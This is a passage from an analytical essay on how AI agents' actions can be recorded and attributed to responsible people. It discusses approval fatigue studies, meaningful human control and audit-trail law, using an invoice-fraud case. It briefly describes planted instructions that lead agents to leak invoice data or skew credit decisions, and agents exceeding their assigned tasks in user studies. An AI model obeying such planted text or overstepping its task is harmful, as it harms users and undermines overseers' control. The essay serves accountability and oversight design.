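A planted instruction is harder to classify if it asks for something the mandate allows, such as paying a verified supplier 3,000 euros for an invoice that nobody submitted. The company might argue that the manager authorised every payment within the limits. The manager could reply that the mandate was for paying the company's debts. The record should show that the payment was within the limits and that nobody entitled to request it had done so, and leave the dispute to whoever has to resolve it.

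In the invoice case, the fraudster changed a fact rather than an instruction. The instruction came from the clerk, so its entry in the record would look normal. The record therefore also needs a source for each important detail of the action. For the account number, the source would be the supplier's file, with the date of the last change and the login that made it.

**Actions beyond the mandate.** Suppose the second agent pays an invoice for 12,000 euros because a faulty check lets it through. The manager's mandate explains why the agent could make payments at all, but the manager did not authorise this one. Bucci and Lu hold that an action outside the scope is unauthorised even if the system is technically capable of it. The record should also identify the check that failed. If the manager later accepts the payment, the company should record that as a new decision with its own date instead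 of adjusting the old limit.

**Actions nobody decided on.** An agent may start work because a timer ran out or another program sent it a message. An April 2026 version of Raut's draft let the principal field stay empty when an agent operates independently. The 22 May version puts the principal in the standard subject field instead. If a field is empty, a reader cannot tell whether there was no principal or the software lost the name.

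"No authorising decision found" also applies only to the records the auditor searched. If the auditor had access to the gateway log but not to the manager's email, the decision may be in the email. Listing the records searched lets a later investigator continue from there. The company may still be liable for running the agent, and somebody presumably decided to set the timer. Those facts belong in the record too, but under "deployer" and "set up by", because running the agent and setting the timer don't amount to authorising the payment.

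### Linking an action to a person without naming them to everyone

A record that leads to a person can also expose that person. The bank doesn't need to know who in the company signed the mandate, and a fraudster who learned the manager's name would know whom to impersonate. But attribution requires only that an entitled investigator can trace the action to the person, so other readers can be shown less.

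Jones advises including only necessary information in a token, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user. South and colleagues discuss credentials that let the holder disclose some claims and withhold others. The manager's credential could prove to the bank that an authorised officer of the company had approved payments up to 10,000 euros, without naming the officer. Prasad and colleagues offer a choice of disclosing the full delegation chain, part of it, or only the current actor. Withholding information in any of these ways reduces what the recipient can check for itself.

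Pseudonyms provide only limited privacy. Luitel warns that even a random task reference can link someone's activity across services, and recommends making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task. A bank that received the same pseudonym with every payment could likewise compile a record of one manager's decisions.

Someone must also keep the list that connects pseudonyms to people for at least as long as the records. If the company keeps the only copy, it could replace the finance manager's name with a junior employee's after a dispute begins. To prevent this, the company can compute a hash from the manager's name and a long, secret random number, and log the hash at the time of the decision. The random number prevents anyone with a staff list from hashing each name and looking for a match. When an investigator needs the name, the company discloses it with the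 number, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the name is the original.

The company could still refuse to disclose the number or claim to have lost it. An outside auditor could hold a copy of the name and number and open it only under conditions that the company and its suppliers had agreed on in advance.

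## When the named person had no real control

An investigator may trace an agent's payment to someone who could not have known what was wrong with it or stopped it. This is the main objection to attributing agents' actions to people. Even when the record is complete, unaltered and true, people tend to blame whoever it names, whether or not that person had any control.

In the invoice case, the clerk and the finance manager are the most likely to take the blame for the 9,400 euros, although neither chose the account that received the money.

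### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to human operators who protect an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, although they had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information. The designers had decided what the control room would display, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe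 that clogged at the start of the accident.

The clerk is in a similar position. If the clerk's screen listed the invoices but not the history of each supplier's bank details, the clerk had no way to notice the change. Most software would still put the clerk at the start of the delegation chain, because the clerk typed the request. Requiring the clerk to click to approve each payment would make them even easier to blame, without necessarily giving them more control.

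The manager had more control, because they could have excluded changed account numbers from the mandate. But if the software offered only a payment limit and a tick box for verified suppliers, the manager was choosing between options the software firm had designed.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, because people in several organisations may help build a single system. Thompson proposed judging each official by what they contributed and whether they could have acted differently, with ignorance and compulsion as possible excuses. He did not conclude that nobody is responsible, or that the person at the top always is.

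By that standard, the clerk has a good excuse, because they did not know the account number had changed. The manager's excuse is weaker, because changing a supplier's bank details is a well-known way to steal money, and a finance manager could be expected to know that.

A series of individually authorised steps may also lead to an outcome that nobody considered when authorising any of them, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?*, which proposes a framework for governing the identities that AI systems use. Companies often decide what an agent may do only implicitly, through the access they give it at deployment. In the invoice case, it may have been reasonable to let the agent pay listed suppliers, and also to let purchasing staff edit bank details without a second signature. Together, the two decisions allowed anyone who could edit the file to redirect a payment.

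The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued more radically in 2004 that it may be unfair to hold any maker or operator of a learning machine responsible for its behaviour, because they cannot predict everything it will do. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

The invoice case is not a clear example of such a gap, because the fraudster is responsible for the theft and several people could have foreseen that somebody might tamper with the supplier's details. It would be closer to a gap if the second agent had sent the money to a stranger unprompted, for reasons nobody could reconstruct. Even then, the company could answer for choosing to run a system it could not fully predict. But accepting a risk is different from deciding to make a payment, and the clerk and the manager may have had no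 say in whether the company used agents.

### Control that counts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out how to design systems so that people remain responsible for what they do. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons, they give two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
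- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

The payment failed the tracking condition. The manager gave the mandate so that the company would pay its debts, but neither agent responded to the relevant fact that the supplier's account number had changed. A system that held every payment to a changed account until somebody confirmed the number would have met the condition much better, even with nobody watching it.

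Tracing seems easier because the record leads to the manager, but the manager may not have had meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present and able to affect part of the process is not enough. People may lack information or options, for example if their only task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They may also be unable to understand what the system can do.

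Whether the manager had meaningful control therefore depends on what they understood in March. If the software firm had explained that its agents check only whether a supplier is on the list, the manager knowingly accepted the risk. If the manager had good reason to believe that the agents also checked account numbers, the record leads to someone who misunderstood what they were authorising. A signal can be attributable even when nobody had meaningful control, because attribution requires that an entitled person made the decision, but not that they understood its consequences.

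### Approval fatigue

NIST warns against relying too heavily on human approval of each action as a remedy. When agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person approves one without thinking. It concludes that such approvals undermine the non-repudiation and accountability they were meant to provide.

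*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of the coding agent Claude Code. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the rate does not prove that users are careless. A better test would include requests that people ought to refuse.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran such a test with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%), and averaged about eight seconds per decision. Some may have welcomed the extra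 help, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of these requests.

NIST mentions "flight plans", which a person approves in advance, as a way to reduce prompts. Yan tested a related idea by having 35 other participants set standing rules for four kinds of action. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the assistant's requests that went beyond the task, although they faced only about 11 prompts instead of 18. An auditor would find a human approval behind 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Participants nevertheless reported high control under every design. The sessions were too short to measure the effect of weeks of prompts.

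Professionals also approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Knowing the risks did not seem to help, since the share was 70% among developers aware of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who were not.

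Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, which spares them hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompts gave people too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

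Even people who try to check an agent's work may miss a problem and feel sure they have not. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's honest assurance that everything was in order is therefore weak evidence.

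Supervision still has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative interfaces in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, although some reported missing actions because the screen changed too quickly.

### What an approval proves

Even if only the clerk can use the signing key, a valid signature on an approval proves only that the clerk pressed the button, not that the clerk read the request or thought about it. An approval is evidence of judgement only if the person approving would probably have refused a bad request.

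*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond to both kinds of request. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

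Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. The ratio in the table is the approval rate for legitimate requests divided by the rate for unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16.3 s |
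| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33.2 s |

Someone who approves everything would have a ratio of 1, and their approvals would tell an auditor nothing about the requests. With the shortest prompt, the volunteers' ratio was not far above 1. Giving them more information raised the ratio considerably. The further gain from linking the steps could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen.

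A clerk might well do worse. Hossain and colleagues point out that unsafe requests would be much rarer at work than in their study, and that habit then becomes the main danger. A clerk would also have less time. Reviewing 200 payments a day at 33 seconds each would take almost two hours. If the company allows twenty minutes, the clerk has six seconds per payment, which is too little for real oversight.

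### When the person can no longer step in

Someone may also lose control after making a sound decision. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp want systems to check "subject agency state", which is whether the person behind a grant of authority can still authorise, redirect, revoke or validate an action when the agent takes it. The person may be normally available, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated.

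Suppose the finance manager falls seriously ill in September. The mandate of 2 March is valid until the end of the year, so the agent keeps paying invoices in October. The record correctly names the manager as the decision authority, but the manager can no longer stop a payment. Bucci and colleagues propose that authority pass to someone designated in advance when the delegator stops responding. In a company, this could be a deputy with the power to suspend the agent. Bucci and colleagues would infer the delegator's state from signals such as their usual pattern of responses, which could amount to monitoring an employee's health. They leave open who should have the authority to judge that state.

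The named person may also have too little power over the other companies involved. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, ask who decides how to divide responsibility when actions pass through chains of agents, platforms and tools, and what choice people have when facing powerful companies. They warn that if the chain becomes opaque, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". For example, a software firm could hold its customers responsible for everything its agents do while keeping the design of its checks secret. The company could then attribute every payment to the finance manager, but nobody outside the firm could tell whether the manager could have prevented the loss.

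### Recording the conditions of a decision

One reply to the objection is to record what the approver saw, how long they had and whether they could refuse. An investigator might then learn that the clerk's screen showed the supplier's name but not the change of account, and that the clerk had six seconds to decide. Those facts would be strong evidence that the clerk was not to blame.

A copy of the screen shows what the clerk could have read, but not whether they read it. A clerk who approves a long log after two seconds cannot have read it, but a two-minute delay doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Time spent is therefore some evidence of care, but it isn't enough to decide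 an individual case.

It is also hard to tell whether the clerk was free to refuse. The screen may have a "deny" button that nobody dares to use because doing so holds up the week's payments. To find out, the company would have to record how often staff refuse requests, and what happens afterwards to the staff and to the requests they refused.

A company could test its approvers by mixing in a few fake payments that they should refuse, then calculate the ratio in the table for its own staff. The tests might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. The numbers are small, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

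A detailed record can also strengthen the company's case against the clerk, for example by proving that the new account number was on the screen for 33 seconds. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the most helpful screen. An investigator should therefore ask what most people would have noticed under the same conditions, not just whether the information was there.

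### Naming those who set the conditions

The company can also attribute design decisions to the people who made them, and list several people with distinct roles. An attribution record can already hold these names and roles, but to address the objection it also needs to include what each person could have known and could have changed.

| Person | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
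|---|---|---|
| Clerk | That the supplier had an invoice due | Very little, unless the screen showed the new account number and let them refuse |
| Finance manager | That fraudsters alter bank details | The mandate, if the software allowed a rule about account numbers |
| Head of purchasing, who runs the supplier file | That one person could edit bank details alone | The editing rules, by requiring a second person |
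| Software firm | What its agents check before they pay | The checks built into the product |

Here the clerk has almost no responsibility for the loss, and the manager shares responsibility with people who would never have appeared in the payment log. This largely answers Elish, who complains that blame falls on the operator when others had at least as much control.

The table only partly solves the problem of many hands. Each person listed can blame the others, and perhaps nobody will act. To avoid this, the company can give one person the duty to explain and fix a failure, without implying that this person was at fault. The company will also have trouble completing the table, because most of the software firm's decisions are outside the company's records and some settings may be defaults that nobody consciously chose.

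Design decisions become more important when automatic checks replace human approval. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from and can block an action without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, it reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, and each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks. But the monitor needs complete records of the agent's actions. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. If a company uses such a monitor, the person who writes its rules has more control over what agents do than anyone who clicks "allow", and the record should name that person.

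### Organisational liability and individual records

Finally, the company could accept liability itself and use individual records only to learn from failures and allocate duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that strict liability requires only a relatively simple form of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The company had that causal control, but the clerk lacked the knowledge needed for criminal responsibility. International rules already separate learning from blame in air accident investigations, whose purpose is to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame or liability.

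This meets the objection for the supplier, but the clerk is less well protected. The records still exist, so a supervisor might consult them before deciding on a promotion, or a court might order the company to produce them. The company can restrict access to the names and promise not to discipline anyone solely because they approved a payment, but the clerk has to rely on the company to keep its word.

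None of these replies helps if an agent does something nobody could have foreseen or stopped. Naming more people would not give anyone control they lacked at the time. An accurate record would identify the author of the mandate and add that no person had meaningful control over this action. The company can still give people more control over later payments. Bucci and colleagues advise matching the strictness of checks to the consequences of an action. For example, the company could ask a person only about the few changed accounts whose owner the bank cannot confirm.

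## What existing law and standards require

No general law yet specifies what the company in the invoice case must record when its agents act. Rules for particular industries come closer, and two of them are older than AI agents. They can be compared by whether a record must arise independently of the person or system it describes, whether it must be protected against alteration, and whether it must name a person. Their legal force also differs. Authorities can punish a company for breaking a regulation, but guidance is voluntary and a bill is not binding until it becomes law.

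### Drug records

Since 1997, US law has required audit trails for electronic records that drug makers and other companies must keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations. The current text, *Controls for closed systems* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails to independently record" when operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

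Under a similar rule, the supplier file in the invoice case would still have shown the old account number and the time of the change.

Companies that commented on the draft rule disagreed about what "independently" meant. When the FDA published the final rule, it explained that the audit trail could be part of the record itself but must not be under the operator's control. Letting operators write or change the trail would defeat its purpose. The agency also rejected a proposal to require trails only for witnessed actions, because people can falsify records when nobody is watching.

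The operator in this rule corresponds to the agent in the definition of a non-bypassable signal. The rule is weaker in that it requires companies to use an audit trail but does not require systems to refuse changes they cannot record.

The FDA also decided which actions belong in the audit trail. It left out switching between screens and typing errors that operators correct before saving, but included turning off an alarm and starting a manufacturing sequence. It refused to limit the trail to "critical" operations because too much of the history would be lost.

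The rule protects the trail from the operator but not necessarily from the company. The FDA accepted that an independent trail could come from inside the organisation that creates the records. It knew that outside firms supplied trusted time stamps and planned to consider whether to require such services, but the current text does not require them. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the FDA's guidance on good manufacturing practice, partly addresses this gap by recommending that system administrators, who may be able to alter files, be independent of the people responsible for the records' content.

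The drug rules also do much to identify who did what. Companies must check that only authorised individuals can sign a record, alter it or "perform the operation at hand". They also need written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures. The 2018 guidance interprets the binding manufacturing rules but is not itself binding. It says that data should be attributable, and that a shared login breaks those rules because it does not identify a unique individual.

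How these rules apply to an AI agent is less clear. In 1997 the FDA wrote that its main concern was "the integrity of human actions", and that it would propose changes if experience showed that devices needed audit trails too. An agent that edits a laboratory result could count as an operator or as a device. Either way, the 2018 guidance requires changes to manufacturing records to be attributable to a specific individual, so an entry with only the agent's identifier would probably not be enough.

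The time stamps could also be too coarse for an agent. The FDA expects a unit of time that is meaningful for documenting human actions. Stamps accurate to the minute might be adequate for a technician's work, but they could not show the order of 20 payments that an agent made within one minute.

The FDA has enforced the audit-trail requirement less strictly than the text suggests. After companies complained about costs, it began reviewing the rules in 2003 and announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the requirement during the review. Companies still had to comply with the underlying rules for each kind of record. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, calls the requirement one of the most under-implemented in its field. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests that a legal requirement does not ensure that companies keep good audit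 trails.

### Trading reports

EU investment firms must report their trades to regulators, normally by the end of the next working day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets out the details. One field identifies the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to execute the trade, for example by choosing the trading venue.

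Regulators want this information because whoever made the decision may be responsible for market abuse. The regulation identifies people by nationality and a national identifier, or by date of birth and part of their name if no such identifier is available. If several people in the firm made the decision, the firm must use criteria it set in advance to determine who had primary responsibility, and report that person. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for the firm to pick a convenient employee after a trade goes wrong, but the report still leaves out the others who made the decision.

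The firm writes the report itself, so the record is not independent, but the firm does not control the regulator's copy. Firms must regularly compare their trading records with data samples from the regulator, as the company in the invoice case would compare its log with the bank's statement. If the regulator provides no samples, the firm compares its records with the reports already submitted. Firms must also look for trades they failed to report, and notify the regulator promptly when they find one.

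These checks can reveal missing reports, but they cannot make the signal impossible to bypass, because a trade takes effect before its report is due and remains valid even if the report never arrives.

### When the answer is an algorithm

If an algorithm made the decision, the firm enters a code for it instead of a person's identifier. Each set of software or trading strategy must have its own code, which the firm must use consistently and never reuse for another algorithm. If a person and an algorithm were both involved in executing the trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, again using criteria set in advance. The report may therefore name nobody at the firm who made a decision about the trade.

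A regulator who wants to find a person has to consult other records, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to keep. The search might go as follows:

1. The regulator takes the algorithm's code and the time of the trade from the report.
2. The firm uses its change records to establish which version was running. For every material change to its trading software, it must be able to determine the date, the nature of the change, who made it and who approved it.
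3. The firm identifies the person who authorised that version for use. Senior management must designate someone to authorise each deployment or substantial update.

The firm must also set limits before deployment, including on the price, value and number of orders. Together, the authorisation and the limits resemble a mandate. A firm that buys its software from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation.

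This procedure identifies the person who authorised the software, but that person did not authorise the trade itself. The requirement for a designated person also applies only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so it excludes those that only suggest trades for people to carry out.

If similar rules applied to the invoice payment, the record would probably lead to whoever approved the second agent's installation. That might be the head of IT, even though the finance manager decided that the agent could make payments. The two decisions can also change at different times. The manager might raise the limit from 10,000 to 20,000 euros on a settings page, and it is uncertain whether the company would have to record this as a material change to the software. An agent may also behave differently because its model's host has updated the model or because it has read a new email, even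 though its code in the report stays the same.

The EU used the same approach again in *RTS on record keeping* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), which requires crypto-asset firms to record the "person or computer algorithm" behind an investment decision. The rules for trading reports may change, though, because the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recommended simplifying them in July 2026. ESMA has not yet considered which data the revised reports should include, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the call for evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026). ESMA has also issued a non-binding briefing for supervisors on algorithmic trading that covers the use of AI.

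### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules are legally binding but cover only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain products. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the company in the invoice case probably has no logging duty under the Act.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers dropped a proposal to link the start to the availability of technical standards, so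 the dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. For an AI agent, this would rule out relying entirely on a report written afterwards.

Article 12 requires automatic recording, but it does not require the recorder to be outside the agent's control, or an action to fail when the recorder fails. A logging function in the agent's own process would qualify, even if the agent could switch it off.

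The article also does not require later changes to the log to be detectable. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might argue that this covers attacks on the logs. But the provider and the deployer are not unauthorised third parties, and either may want to edit the log after a dispute begins.

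The general duty also leaves out names. A log could comply with it by recording every tool call under an agent's identifier, without recording who gave the agent its authority. The Act does require names in one case, which concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. For these systems, Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log:

- the start and end of each use;
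- the database against which the system checked the input;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

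Lawmakers were therefore willing to require names where a mistake could lead to someone's arrest. But even this log names only the people who checked the match, and someone else may have decided to search for that person. In the invoice case, a similar rule would identify whoever verified the supplier's account number, but not the manager who authorised payments.

### Retention and human oversight

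Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

The six-month minimum may be too short for a commercial dispute. If a supplier complained eight months after a payment, a company that had kept its logs only for the minimum period might no longer have the relevant ones. The drug rules require the audit trail to be kept as long as the record it covers. The six-month minimum also applies only to logs under the company's control, which may be few if a vendor hosts the agent.

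Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

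A company could satisfy these requirements with a staff plan that lists its overseers, without linking any log entry to them. The overseer may also not be the person with authority over the decision. For example, an operations supervisor might be able to stop an agent without having the right to approve its spending. Still, the duty partly addresses the objection to naming people who had no real control, because it requires someone to have the power to intervene.

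Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the standards will describe how providers can comply. Once the EU has published a standard in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will benefit from a presumption of conformity. The most relevant international project is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, which was a draft in 2025. A final version could recommend tamper protection or fields for human approvals, but standards are voluntary, and providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

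### Credit decisions and chains of agents

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses a credit application to disclose the specific reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. These reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This applies whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

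Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a difficulty with chains of agents in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. They work for a consultancy and had deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. In a chain, one agent may retrieve documents, another interpret them and a third combine the results. A lender that logs only the last agent's output may be unable to tell which document contributed which factor to the outcome.

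Suppose a planted value in an applicant's file leads the second agent to treat the applicant as high risk. The third agent then refuses the application, and the lender's notice cites insufficient income. The notice is inaccurate even if every agent stayed within its permissions and the lender believed the explanation. Guda and colleagues therefore argue that the lender must be able to reconstruct each decision as well as prevent attacks.

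In their own deployment, internal audits revealed the most consequential failures, rather than tests with simulated attacks. The agents' document store still contained an outdated policy, so the agents kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The system also logged tool calls, but nobody could match them to their cases. Their solution is to record the messages between agents and link each one to a case identifier.

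Guda and colleagues also read the credit rules as requiring a "traceable decision-maker", but the wording they quote concerns reasons, not people. A lender could presumably comply by showing exactly which factors led to a refusal, even if it could not name an employee who made the decision. Those factors are useful to the applicant but do not identify who had authority over the decision.

Some official guidance has also changed. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders using AI that they could not rely on a standard checklist of reasons unless those reasons were accurate. It withdrew the document in May 2025, but Guda and colleagues point out that the underlying requirement in Regulation B remains in force. US bank supervisors revised their model risk guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI, which they consider new and rapidly evolving. Banks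 that use agents therefore have to rely on general risk management practices.

The table compares the binding rules. None of them guarantees a record that is independent of an AI agent, protected even from the deployer, and linked to the person who authorised the agent's action.

| Rules | Independent of what it records? | Protected against alteration? | Names a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug records | Yes, outside the operator's control, although the company may run the recorder | Yes, and earlier entries must stay visible | Yes for people's entries and signatures; less clear for AI agents |
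| EU trading reports | No, the firm writes the report, but a regulator receives a copy | Yes, through data security and checks on the report's source | A person or an algorithm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Not necessarily; recording must be automatic | No express requirement for tamper-evidence in the logging articles | Only those who verify remote biometric matches |
| US credit refusals | Not addressed by the rule on reasons | Not addressed by the rule on reasons | No, the rule requires accurate reasons |

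### Guidance and proposed law

Voluntary guidance on agents covers more of what an audit needs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. A separate principle, traceable identity, covers which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

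The companion report divides the work among several parties.

| Party | Records | Identity and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No specific duty under the auditability principle | Supply evidence of the model's origin and announce material changes |
| Agent developer | Build the logging and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did | Let agents carry verifiable proof of who authorised them and for what |
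| Deployer | Configure logging, protect the logs and monitor them for alerts | Set identity policies and manage credentials |
| Cloud platform | No specific duty under the auditability principle | Tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs |

In the invoice case, the software firm would therefore build the mechanism that carries proof of the manager's authorisation, and the company would configure it. Organisations would also need a policy for agents that keep running after the authorising user's session ends. An organisation could let the agent's credentials expire, transfer them or require a new authorisation.

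This division makes sense because the developer cannot know every company's approval rules, and the deployer may not be able to change the agent's code. But it leaves the deployer to protect the logs, so an injured supplier would still want an outside witness.

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite little evidence of convergence on tamper-evident trails. The passage they quote from the EU AI Act requires automatic logs, and the one from a Chinese safety framework calls for operational logs of system and user activities, but neither mentions protection against tampering. NIST's agent identity project has not yet produced a practice guide on these points.

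US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Luitel discusses, would generally require real-time records. Such records leave less opportunity to invent an account later, but the agent could still write them itself. The bill also might not close the gap between companies' records that arose in the disputed shirt purchase.
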